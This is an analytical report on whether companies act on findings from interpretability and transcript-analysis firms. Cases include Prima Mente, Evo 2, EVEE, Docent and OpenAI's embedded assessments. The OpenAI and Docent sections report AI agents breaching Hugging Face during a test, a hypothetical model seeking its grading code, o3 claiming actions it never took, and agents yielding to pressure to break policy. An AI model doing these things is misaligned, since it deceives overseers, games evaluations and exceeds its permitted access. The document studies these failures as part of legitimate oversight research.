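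The OPTIMA result is some evidence against a handling error, because a quirk of one study would not normally appear in another. It could if both studies collected patients' blood differently from healthy people's, which is plausible in dementia research. A laboratory could test for this directly by dividing one person's blood among several tubes, processing them after different delays and checking whether the classifier's score changed.

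Fragments also vary for reasons unrelated to disease. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a pilot study of Finnish twins, found that the amount of DNA in the blood, and how much of the genome it covered, varied substantially between people. It found no methylation marker significantly associated with memory performance. This is consistent with methylation's poor result in OPTIMA, although the twin study measured memory, not Alzheimer's diagnoses.

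Researchers might also have thought of fragment length without Pleiades. Length is one of the easiest things to measure about a piece of DNA, and cancer researchers were already studying fragment patterns in patients' blood in 2019. A statistician could have applied the same selection procedure to each of the standard measurements from cancer research and tested the selected ones on OPTIMA, without a foundation model or an SAE.

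Goodfire would reply that interpretability helped the team decide what to try first, which the company calls "hypothesis triage". The team had expected methylation to matter most and turned to length because of what it saw inside Pleiades. This account of the discovery is believable, and a good hint can save months when there are thousands of candidates. But nobody appears to have tried the statistician's approach beforehand, so the case does not reach level 5 on the evidence scale.

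### What Prima Mente did next

According to Goodfire's customer story, the biomarkers were "currently undergoing experimental validation" and would appear in a forthcoming publication. Balsam was more cautious on The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026, calling the work a pilot study that needed more groups of patients and saying that the companies were "considering wet lab analyses". The validation does not appear to have been published by December 2026. Such work can easily take longer than a year, so the lack of a publication does not suggest that the finding failed.

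SANDBOX, a British study that Prima Mente sponsors, is the obvious place to test the signal. According to MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025), the study is enrolling 1,000 patients whose family doctors have referred them for possible dementia. Each has blood tests, genetic tests and computer-based memory tests in addition to standard care. A group of this size would narrow the intervals considerably. The study would also show whether the signal persists in ordinary clinics, where staff use new collection kits that keep blood at room temperature.

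But Prima Mente did not start SANDBOX because of the finding. The UK regulator's entry, Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX*, dates the ethics committee's opinion to March 2025, ten months before Goodfire published. The entry lists "epigenetic markers" among the study's measurements, a term broad enough to cover fragment length without a change of plan. Sequencing shows the length of each fragment anyway, so Prima Mente could test the finding on SANDBOX samples without changing how it collects them. NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX*, a page for patients, says the Edinburgh study site is still in preparation, with a start date of September 2026, and does not mention fragment length.

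Prima Mente's account comes mainly from an interview that its co-founder Hannah Madan gave to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. GEN reports that Pleiades is in use in SANDBOX at 15 sites and describes the test as analysing methylation. Later in the article, it adds that fragment patterns "can act as a novel class of biomarkers", but credits this to Pleiades and does not name Goodfire. Prima Mente has clearly accepted the finding as part of its scientific case, and its chief executive, Ravi Solanki, co-wrote the January post, but neither fact shows that the company changed its test.

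There is even less sign of a change to the model. Goodfire says its work provided insights for improving Pleiades' design but doesn't list them. *Scaling Pleiades*, by the cloud company Nebius, describes Prima Mente's plans for 2026 in some detail, including more than 60 trillion tokens of data, measurements of proteins as well as DNA, and eventually a model with over 100 billion parameters. Nothing in these plans depends on fragment length, and Madan told GEN that the company had believed in bigger models from the beginning. However, Nebius was promoting its own computers, so it had little reason to mention Goodfire.

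The case reaches level 3 because Prima Mente's researchers helped test a finding about their own model, although the test was small. It would reach level 4 if Prima Mente confirmed that it had started a laboratory experiment or changed its test because of fragment length. Goodfire calls Prima Mente a customer and lists its own Ember platform as the service provided, but neither company has published a price.

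Any test would also have to compete with tests for proteins in the blood. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared four of them for Alzheimer's, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). One measures the ratio of pTau217 to beta-amyloid to assess whether a patient has the plaques typical of the disease. A DNA test could still be useful if it detected patients whom the protein tests missed. GEN reports that Pleiades' success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's rose from 89% to 97% when Prima Mente combined it with protein markers. No comparable figure exists for the eleven length measures, but SANDBOX collects both kinds of data from the same patients, which could be used to calculate one.

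### Evo 2 and the Arc Institute

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has associated itself with Goodfire's work more publicly than Prima Mente has. In February 2025, Arc released the DNA model Evo 2 in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Both were trained on genomes from every branch of life and can process a million letters of DNA at once. Goodfire worked with Arc before the release and published its first findings on the same day.

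Goodfire used SAEs to find features in Evo 2 that matched known biological structures. One kind responded to DNA that codes for α-helices, the coils found in many proteins. This is striking because Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, not on protein structures.

These findings, like the tree of life that Goodfire later recovered from the model, were mostly things biologists already knew. Looking for known biology is a sensible way to check a new tool, because verifying a feature that matches nothing in the textbooks requires an experiment. But it gave Arc little reason to change its own research. The fragment-length finding was more useful to Prima Mente's research, even though the evidence for it is weaker, because it pointed to something the company could measure.

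The research appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi and colleagues, who included several Goodfire researchers. They publicly released the model, the SAE and a classifier that finds exons, the parts of a gene that remain after a cell edits its working copy. The classifier uses Evo 2's activations directly, without the SAE, which is the approach Kantamneni and colleagues would have recommended for a task with plenty of labelled examples.

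Scientists have since used Evo 2 for many purposes. *Genomics, Proteomics, Bioinformatics*, the website Astrobiology's summary of the research, lists predictions of genetic risk in Alzheimer's patients and of the effects of mutations in domesticated animals. Arc's own researchers used the model to design viruses that infect bacteria, which might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. These applications use the model's predictions or the sequences it generates, and the summary does not connect any of them to an SAE feature.

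Goodfire had hoped that its features would also help with design. In its launch-day announcement, Goodfire described promising experiments in steering Evo 2 to generate particular kinds of DNA, but cautioned that the work was "still in its early stages". If a biologist obtained a working virus by steering after ordinary sampling had failed, that would be much stronger evidence than any feature that matches textbook biology.

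Arc could not have used the findings to improve the released versions of Evo 2, because Goodfire had to study a model that Arc had already trained. Goodfire says its work revealed where Evo 2's predictions reflect biology and where they reflect artefacts in the data. Cleaning up those artefacts would be a natural change for a successor, but neither organisation has reported making it. The case is at level 2. It has better confirmation from the client than Goodfire's other scientific cases, since Arc's researchers signed a peer-reviewed paper, but they confirmed a description of the model, not a change to it. Whether Arc paid for the work is not public.

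### Mayo Clinic and 4.2 million genetic variants

Evo 2 is also the basis of Goodfire's work with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group. When doctors sequence the DNA of a child with an unexplained illness, they find variants, places where the DNA differs from a standard human sequence. They look these up in a public database called ClinVar. About 2 million of the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar are labeled "uncertain significance", which gives a doctor little to act on.

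In April 2026 Goodfire released the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), a free website that predicts how likely each genetic variant is to cause disease. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how it works. The software runs Evo 2 on the standard sequence and on the altered one, and records how the activations differ at each position. A probe then turns these differences into one score.

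Averaging is the simplest way to shorten the series, but it hides which features changed together. Suppose the software tracks two features at two positions. If both change at the same position, the differences are (1, 1) and (0, 0). If they change at different positions, the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) either way. Multiplying the two differences at each position and then averaging the products gives 0.5 when the features change together and 0 when they don't. EVEE's probe uses such products for many pairs of features, so it can learn, for example, that a change matters only inside a particular structure.

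*EVEE* (Pearce et al., 2026) reports that its probe scored an AUROC of 0.997 on 833,000 single-letter variants. Goodfire's announcement gives the same score for 839,000 variants. The probe also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although it was trained only on single-letter changes. The paper reports that the probe outperformed existing predictors, including some that took years to develop.

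The score is based on variants that experts had already labelled in ClinVar. It may therefore overstate how well EVEE does on the 2 million variants that experts could not settle, which are the ones doctors most need help with. The labels are also not fully independent of computer predictions. Laboratories often consult older prediction tools when they classify a variant, so a new tool can score well partly by agreeing with those tools.

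A classifier can also score well by identifying the gene and ignoring the mutation. For example, a hypothetical database might contain 100 variants in one gene, 95 of them harmful, and 100 in another, 5 of them harmful. A classifier that used only the gene's identity would have an AUROC of 0.95. The standard precaution is to test on genes that were absent from training. It is unclear from Goodfire's announcement whether the 0.997 comes from such a test.

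Goodfire is aware of the problem. It tested a different probe on 12,565 variants from 581 proteins, and excluded those proteins and their close relatives from training. In a separate analysis of other probes, it warned that a few large gene families could account for a high overall score. Similar results for EVEE, broken down by gene, would be more useful for judging its value than an AUROC reported to another decimal place.

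The best check on EVEE so far uses laboratory measurements instead of ClinVar's labels. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make thousands of mutations in one gene and measure each one's effect on living cells. Pearce and colleagues report that the probe's performance carried over to scans of four genes: BRCA1, BRCA2 and TP53, which are involved in cancer, and LDLR, which affects cholesterol. This is good evidence that the probe has learned something about biology. But these genes are among the most thoroughly studied in medicine, so it is less clear how well the probe works on genes that ClinVar has little information about.

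EVEE also generates explanations for its predictions. A second set of probes estimates whether a variant disrupts known features of the genome, such as the places where a cell cuts and joins its working copy of a gene. A language model turns these estimates into a paragraph. Another language model graded the explanations for 154 well-understood variants and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written only from basic facts about the variant. The difference suggests that the probes contribute useful information. Grades from geneticists would be more convincing, and the method would need to work on variants whose mechanism nobody has published.

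Goodfire admits that these probes can identify only known kinds of disruption and suggests that SAEs might find others. The collaboration began with larger ambitions, including discovering new biomarkers inside genomic models. The resulting tool, EVEE, instead applies existing biological concepts to far more variants than experts could examine by hand.

Mayo also stands to gain if the tool succeeds. In announcing the collaboration, Goodfire disclosed that "Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology" and that any revenue would support its patient care, education and research. The disclosure does not specify whether this interest takes the form of shares, royalties or something else. Such arrangements are common at research hospitals and don't make the results wrong, but Mayo's support differs from the judgement of an outside customer that paid for EVEE and could have chosen a competitor.

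No clinic is publicly known to have changed a diagnosis, a laboratory test or a treatment because of EVEE. Goodfire stresses that the predictions are not diagnoses and that an expert should review every explanation. In May 2026 it released software that lets AI assistants query EVEE. In a post reproduced in Backlist's *Goodfire open-sources EVEE MCP for genetic variant effect prediction* (2026), Goodfire said that the community's response had "blown away" the team, but it named no hospital. EVEE is therefore at level 1, a demonstration on an open model, although Goodfire collaborated with a potential user and produced a working product.

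If a clinic adopted EVEE, it could work out how much difference the tool made, because Pearce and colleagues have published all their predictions alongside the scores of older tools such as AlphaMissense and CADD. AlphaMissense covers only mutations that change one building block of a protein. CADD covers the whole genome but combines more than 100 kinds of information in ways that are hard to disentangle. Where all three tools agree, a doctor would have reached the same decision without EVEE. The clinic could therefore list the uncertain variants on which EVEE disagrees with both older tools, test some of them in the laboratory and see which tool was right.

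### Radical AI and new materials

In July 2025, Goodfire announced a partnership with Radical AI, a start-up that uses AI to develop new materials, to advance materials science through interpretability. Models that propose new materials are promising subjects for this work because, if researchers found a feature associated with unstable crystals, they could steer the model away from it and check the results in a laboratory.

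It is unclear whether a reported 30% gain in viable materials came from this partnership, so the figure is not evidence that Radical AI changed its models or experiments. "Viable" could mean anything from stable in a computer simulation to successfully made in a laboratory. The size of the gain is also ambiguous, since 30% could mean, for example, a rise from 10 to 13 viable candidates per 100 or from 10 to 40.

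The company could easily match a rise from 10 to 13 without interpretability by generating 30% more candidates and throwing away the failures. This would cost little if a simulation could identify the failures, but a lot if a chemist had to make each candidate.

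## What frontier developers do with outside interpretability teams

Frontier developers have their own interpretability researchers, who already have access to the models and training data. For example, Anthropic's own staff ran the steering experiment to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised tests. A small company with one scientific model, by contrast, may have nobody on staff who can study the model's internals.

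Such a developer might still want outsiders for their skills and tools, or because the public has little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) emphasises trust, arguing that outside assessments help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. To earn the public's trust, a developer has to let somebody else publish the results, which it could keep private if it only wanted help.

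In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted developers to bring in evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Anthropic pledged to do this, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access."

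### Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, Transluce and the independent evaluator METR in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is assessing whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is to place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to analyse models' internals.

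*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who "will use their findings to make safety improvements". Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work progresses. OpenAI's statement that its own researchers will use the findings is stronger evidence than the same statement from a seller would be, but it is a plan that OpenAI made before the work had produced any public results.

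In an invented example of such monitoring, OpenAI saves a copy of the model every 100 steps during reinforcement learning, and Goodfire trains a probe to detect when the model is looking for the code that grades its work. The probe flags 1% of attempts at step 1,000, 2% at step 1,500 and 11% at step 2,000. Most of the flagged attempts come from 300 of the 2,000 training tasks, and inspection shows that the model can open the grading code in all 300.

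Goodfire's report on those tasks would put the case at level 2 on the five-level scale. OpenAI could test the finding by restarting two copies from step 1,500, one without the 300 tasks and one without 300 tasks chosen at random. If only the first copy stopped looking for the grading code, OpenAI would have good evidence that the tasks caused the behavior (level 3). Removing them from the main run would be level 4. Level 5 would also require evidence that OpenAI would not have found the same tasks through its existing monitors or by having a language model read the transcripts.

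Mowshowitz comments that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That fits OpenAI's description of the role, since a contractor answers mainly to the client's staff. But Mowshowitz is inferring this from the role and reports no fee, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention payment, so neither source establishes that OpenAI is a paying customer.

Developers might be more likely to use findings from contract work than from an independent audit. Researchers who ask for help with a training run have a reason to act on the answer, and a contractor who works beside them can explain it and help fix the problem. But a contractor who wants more work has less reason to publish an embarrassing fault, or to report that the client ignored it.

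Goodfire does not appear to have published any results from the assignment as of December 5, 2026. That was less than three weeks after the announcement, so the lack of published results means little. The case has no level yet because neither company has described a specific finding.

### Transluce's terms

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The pilot mostly studies behaviour, so it is interpretability only in a broad sense.

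Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

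Transluce worked without payment, which removes one reason to please OpenAI, but it still needs OpenAI's cooperation to get the broader access it wants. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

The restriction on internal models is the biggest obstacle to learning whether OpenAI acts on Transluce's findings. A model still in training is unreleased, so if Transluce found a fault in one and OpenAI changed the training run in response, the public report would have to omit the result, although the board committee would see it.

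### The dispute over access

Many AI safety researchers objected that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not pre-approved.

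OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described it as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

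Apollo has since become more critical. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Transluce had already acknowledged that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

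The critics mainly worry that assessors will miss problems. The same limits on access also make it hard to find out what happens after an assessor reports a problem. If OpenAI's researchers decide to remove 300 tasks from a training run, they will probably discuss it in meetings and on Slack. An assessor who can see neither has to rely on OpenAI to explain what it did and why.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

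OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times the startup's February 2026 valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff scrambled to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI.

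Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. If the October 2026 essay is right that researchers can read neurons directly, training runs could become easier to monitor. The talks with Goodfire took place over several months, so Altman may have been interested before the essay appeared.

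Other researchers were less impressed, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far.

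Mowshowitz relays The Information's report that Goodfire refused to be acquired by OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Refusing made commercial sense, since other developers would hesitate to show their models to an OpenAI subsidiary and Goodfire could have lost much of its market. Its owners may also have expected a higher price later.

The talks suggest that OpenAI's leaders saw great potential in Goodfire and doubted that their existing staff could do the same work as quickly. They are poor evidence that OpenAI had used any of Goodfire's findings, because a buyer of a research company pays for its staff, its software and what they might achieve in future, and may also want to keep them from competitors. Exploring a purchase also takes much less commitment than making one.

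A purchase price also doesn't measure how useful any one finding is. A developer could pay billions for a company and never change a model because of its research. A kitchenware shop could use a finding that cost a few hundred dollars to fix its chatbot. The talks would be more informative if OpenAI had first let Goodfire examine the agents that caused the breaches, then changed their training because of what it found.

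### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. The online reference site Longterm Wiki lists Anthropic as an investor in Goodfire's $50 million Series A funding round, which the investment firm Menlo Ventures led. It is unclear how much Anthropic invested.

As an investor in Goodfire, Anthropic can profit from Goodfire's sales to other companies even if its own researchers never use Goodfire's tools. It may also want interpretability to develop faster than one laboratory could manage, or to keep up with what others discover. None of these motives requires Anthropic to change a Claude model because of a Goodfire finding. Anthropic's own researchers developed the method that turns activations into sentences, one of the company's most distinctive tools.

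Anthropic's minority stake in Goodfire complicates Goodfire's position at OpenAI, because Goodfire's researchers will be studying the training runs of Anthropic's rival. A minority investor would not normally have any right to confidential information about the company's clients, but OpenAI still has a legitimate reason to control what embedded staff can see and where they work afterwards. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for the assessments.

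In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire named Microsoft, another large developer, as a partner. Microsoft trains its own models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, so the partnership could involve either business. It could also mean joint research or a shared sales effort. Without a specific finding, the partnership can't be placed on the scale.

Goodfire's work on Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset, is the best-documented case at a model developer, although Ai2's models are smaller than frontier models and Ai2 may not have been a client. Ai2 publishes its preference data, so anyone can check whether the next version still contains the problematic pairs. OpenAI does not publish the data behind its leading models, so outsiders have to rely on what its assessors are contractually allowed to disclose.

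### Which terms would reveal a change to a training run

Apollo has negotiated some of the most useful terms. According to the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to discuss the limits on Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

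Apollo also sees records of training interventions, which are changes OpenAI makes to a model's training. These records could be very informative if an assessor could publish even their dates. Suppose Goodfire reported the 300 faulty tasks on a Monday and OpenAI removed exactly those tasks on Wednesday. Coincidence would be unlikely, though the timing would not prove that the report caused the change. If OpenAI had removed them the week before, Goodfire's finding could not have been the reason.

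Records may show what OpenAI changed without explaining why. An employee might tell an assessor that the team removed the tasks because of Goodfire's probe. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor could publish this only after confirming it independently or getting a formal attestation from OpenAI. The rule keeps offhand remarks from becoming public claims about the company. It also lets OpenAI officially confirm a change, which would be much better evidence than Goodfire's own account. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include employee discussions and attestation, so Goodfire may be able to use the same procedure.

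OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of the seven principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a fault that criminals could exploit, and it allows a report to describe the fault and the repair together. But if the report covered only the repaired model, readers would never learn that anything had changed. Goodfire could avoid this by publishing its findings with OpenAI's response to each, including the ones that led to no change. For findings too sensitive to describe, it could report only how many there were.

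Even a complete list would not show whether OpenAI needed interpretability to find the faults. METR's assignment could help answer that question. OpenAI has asked METR to search the large reinforcement learning run for failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed, using checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. If Goodfire studied the same run and both teams recorded their findings before comparing notes, METR's work would be a baseline. OpenAI could have discovered any fault that METR found in the transcripts without reading activations. A fault that only Goodfire found, and that OpenAI then fixed, would be a strong candidate for level 5.

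METR's October 2026 report on its earlier work at OpenAI, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, disclosed that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can see from these publications that OpenAI changed its practice, but they can't tell how much METR contributed to the change, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a strong reason to monitor its models more closely.

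## Free tools from nonprofits and what their users changed

Some users of free tools are academics, who have good reasons to publish their mistakes, so it is easier to find out what they changed than what OpenAI changed. In the best-documented case, researchers at Princeton University used Docent, Transluce's software for analysing AI agents, and then withdrew results that had cost about $1,000 to produce.

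### How Docent reads transcripts

An agent's transcript records everything the agent wrote, the tools it called and what those tools returned. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, Transluce's short introduction to Docent, notes that a transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so nobody can read thousands of transcripts.

Suppose the kitchenware shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can issue refunds, and some customers receive the wrong amount. With Docent, the shop would investigate in roughly six steps:

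1. The shop uploads its transcripts, with details such as which version of the agent was running.
2. An engineer describes the problem in ordinary words, such as "refunds the wrong amount".
3. Docent helps the engineer turn this into a rubric, a set of rules precise enough for a language model to apply. The engineer has to decide, for example, whether a refund that leaves out postage counts as wrong.
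4. A language model reads each transcript and applies the rubric.
5. Docent groups similar cases, and database queries count how many came from each version of the agent.
6. The engineer checks a sample by hand and revises the rubric if the language model has misjudged it.

An AI assistant can also run much of the investigation. It produces a report that cites every run behind each claim, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*.

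Writing the rubric is hard. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce co-founder said that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy. The Princeton researchers avoided such vague terms. One of their rubrics flags an agent that fails at the same step on a website at least twice in a row without trying anything different. It caught an agent that clicked the same way three times on a pop-up that would not close.

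Docent doesn't read activations, so it works on closed models too, but it can't show what inside a model caused a mistake. It is essentially an elaborate LLM-as-judge, so its successes support the sceptics' advice to try simple methods first. Those successes fit the five-level scale only if interpretability includes the study of behaviour.

### The leaked test questions

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents on standard tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs, costing about $40,000 in total, across nine models and nine benchmarks. The researchers analysed 2,184 of the transcripts with Docent, using GPT-5 as the judge.

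One of the benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, tests whether an agent can handle customer service for an airline, such as changing a booking. Its official code included an agent that reads some worked examples before it starts. The Docent analysis showed that these examples included tasks from the test itself, so the agent's scores were not a valid measure of its ability.

Kapoor and colleagues excluded all of that agent's results from their analysis. They also removed the results from the public leaderboard, according to a notice dated December 8, 2025 on the page *TAU-bench Airline*. The notice doesn't mention Docent, but it refers readers to the appendix that explains Docent's role. Kapoor and colleagues have thus confirmed both the change and the reason for it. None of the clients in the earlier cases has done this for a finding. Kapoor and colleagues thank two of Docent's creators for feedback,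 but neither creator is an author of the paper.

The case reaches level 4 because the researchers changed an experiment in response to a finding. It doesn't reach level 5 because a few lines of code could have found any exact copies of the test tasks among the worked examples before the team spent anything. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators who look only at final scores would never have caught the leak. They are probably right, but evaluators can also check the input files.

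The researchers checked Docent's flags by hand and agreed with 87% of 49 on one benchmark, 94% of 36 on another and all 31 on a third. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed, which would have required much more reading. They also could not tell whether fixing a flagged error would have let the agent finish its task or only exposed the next error.

### The faulty airline tasks

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a bigger problem with the same benchmark. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, they studied 13 models on its 50 tasks. They began with tasks that agents almost never passed and that more capable agents failed relatively more often, because this pattern suggests a fault in the task. They then used two language models through Docent to judge whether the agents' answers should have counted as correct, and checked each question by hand.

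They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

The researchers used a strict score, pass^5, which is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would do this only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% (equivalent to 10.4 tasks out of 50) to 40.0% (10 out of 25). Agents had therefore scored almost nothing on the faulty half, partly because the researchers started with the tasks that agents almost never passed.

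Princeton now warns, on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, that 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues. Its main results use only the other 26, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton would probably have removed most of the 24 without Docent. The warning page links to a study by a different group, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge had already found many of the same errors. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is less independent than the HAL paper, because two of its authors work at Transluce.

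On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. The kitchenware shop would want to know this before letting either model issue refunds.

Transluce itself has also used Docent to improve a benchmark score. It found that InterCode, a coding benchmark, lacked some software packages that agents needed. Adding them raised GPT-4o's score from 68.6% to 78%. This is a level 1 demonstration because the tool's maker did the work.

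### What other tools would have found

Docent has free competitors. One is Inspect Scout, an open-source library for scanning transcripts, built by Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used it to look for answers that agents could see, broken tools, unclear answer formats and tasks that agents could pass by guessing. They confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that their human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. The scanners missed other flaws, and their accuracy varied considerably between benchmarks. Two of the paper's authors work at the institute, so this evidence also comes partly from the tool's makers.

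Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts an evaluator must scan before a clean result means much. If a fraction r of transcripts contain a flaw and the scanner notices a fraction s of those, the chance that it finds nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − r·s)ⁿ.

If 5% of transcripts are flawed and the scanner has a 50% chance of detecting each flawed one, the chance that it detects none falls below 5% at about 120 transcripts. With 50 transcripts, one for each airline task, that chance is 28%.

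Evaluators can find many flaws without transcripts. Mohl and colleagues cite a test of BenchGuard, an automated auditor, on a science benchmark. With one model, it found 83.3% of the flaws without full transcripts and 91.7% with them. An auditor could have found the leaked airline tasks by reading the files.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made similar corrections with its own software. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI built transcript tools and used them to find and fix cases of cheating in its evaluations.

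Commercial products also compete in this area. *Transect* (2026), a paper introducing another transcript tool, lists LangSmith, Langfuse and Weights & Biases' Weave among the platforms for inspecting and monitoring agents. The HAL team was already using Weave to record every model call when it spent $1,000 on the compromised runs. The recordings alone did not reveal the leak, because somebody still had to analyse them. The team chose Docent for the analysis because it made new rubrics easy to write and worked well with its existing records.

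### Users who have not described a change

Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors, reports that more than 25 organisations have used Docent. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, government evaluators and the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, has integrated Docent.

Transluce also says in the appeal that its systems helped developers "align frontier models like Claude 4" and, more specifically, that Docent was part of the safety analysis before Claude 4's release. Anthropic could have used Docent to confirm that the model was ready, to find a fault and fix it, or to find a fault and release the model anyway. Only fixing a fault would be acting on a finding, and Transluce doesn't describe a fix.

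Transluce is similarly vague about what followed its own pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3. It found that o3 persistently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Transluce cites press coverage and the report's large social media audience as evidence of impact. Those are reasonable measures for an organisation that wants the public to know about faults, but they don't show whether OpenAI changed the model.

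### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, a website run by the nonprofit Decode Research, is closer to interpretability in the narrow sense. Anyone can use it to look up features in open models without training an SAE. It also offers steering and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another as a model produces an answer.

One Neuronpedia page describes a feature in the earliest layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A language model labelled the feature "fragment". When active, the feature raises the score of "ing" as the next token by up to 1.17 and lowers the score of "fragment" by up to 1.45. This makes sense if Gemma has just read "fragment", since "ing" is more likely to come next than a second "fragment".

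But the feature is active on 1.859% of tokens, about one in 54, and the word "fragment" is much rarer than that in ordinary text. The feature must respond to other things too, so the label probably describes only its strongest responses. A developer who relied on the label when steering a model with this feature could easily change unrelated behaviour.

Neuronpedia hosts features for Google's Gemma and a section on natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's method for turning activations into sentences. This doesn't mean that either company relies on the site. Gemma is an open model, so outsiders can study it and publish features without Google's involvement.

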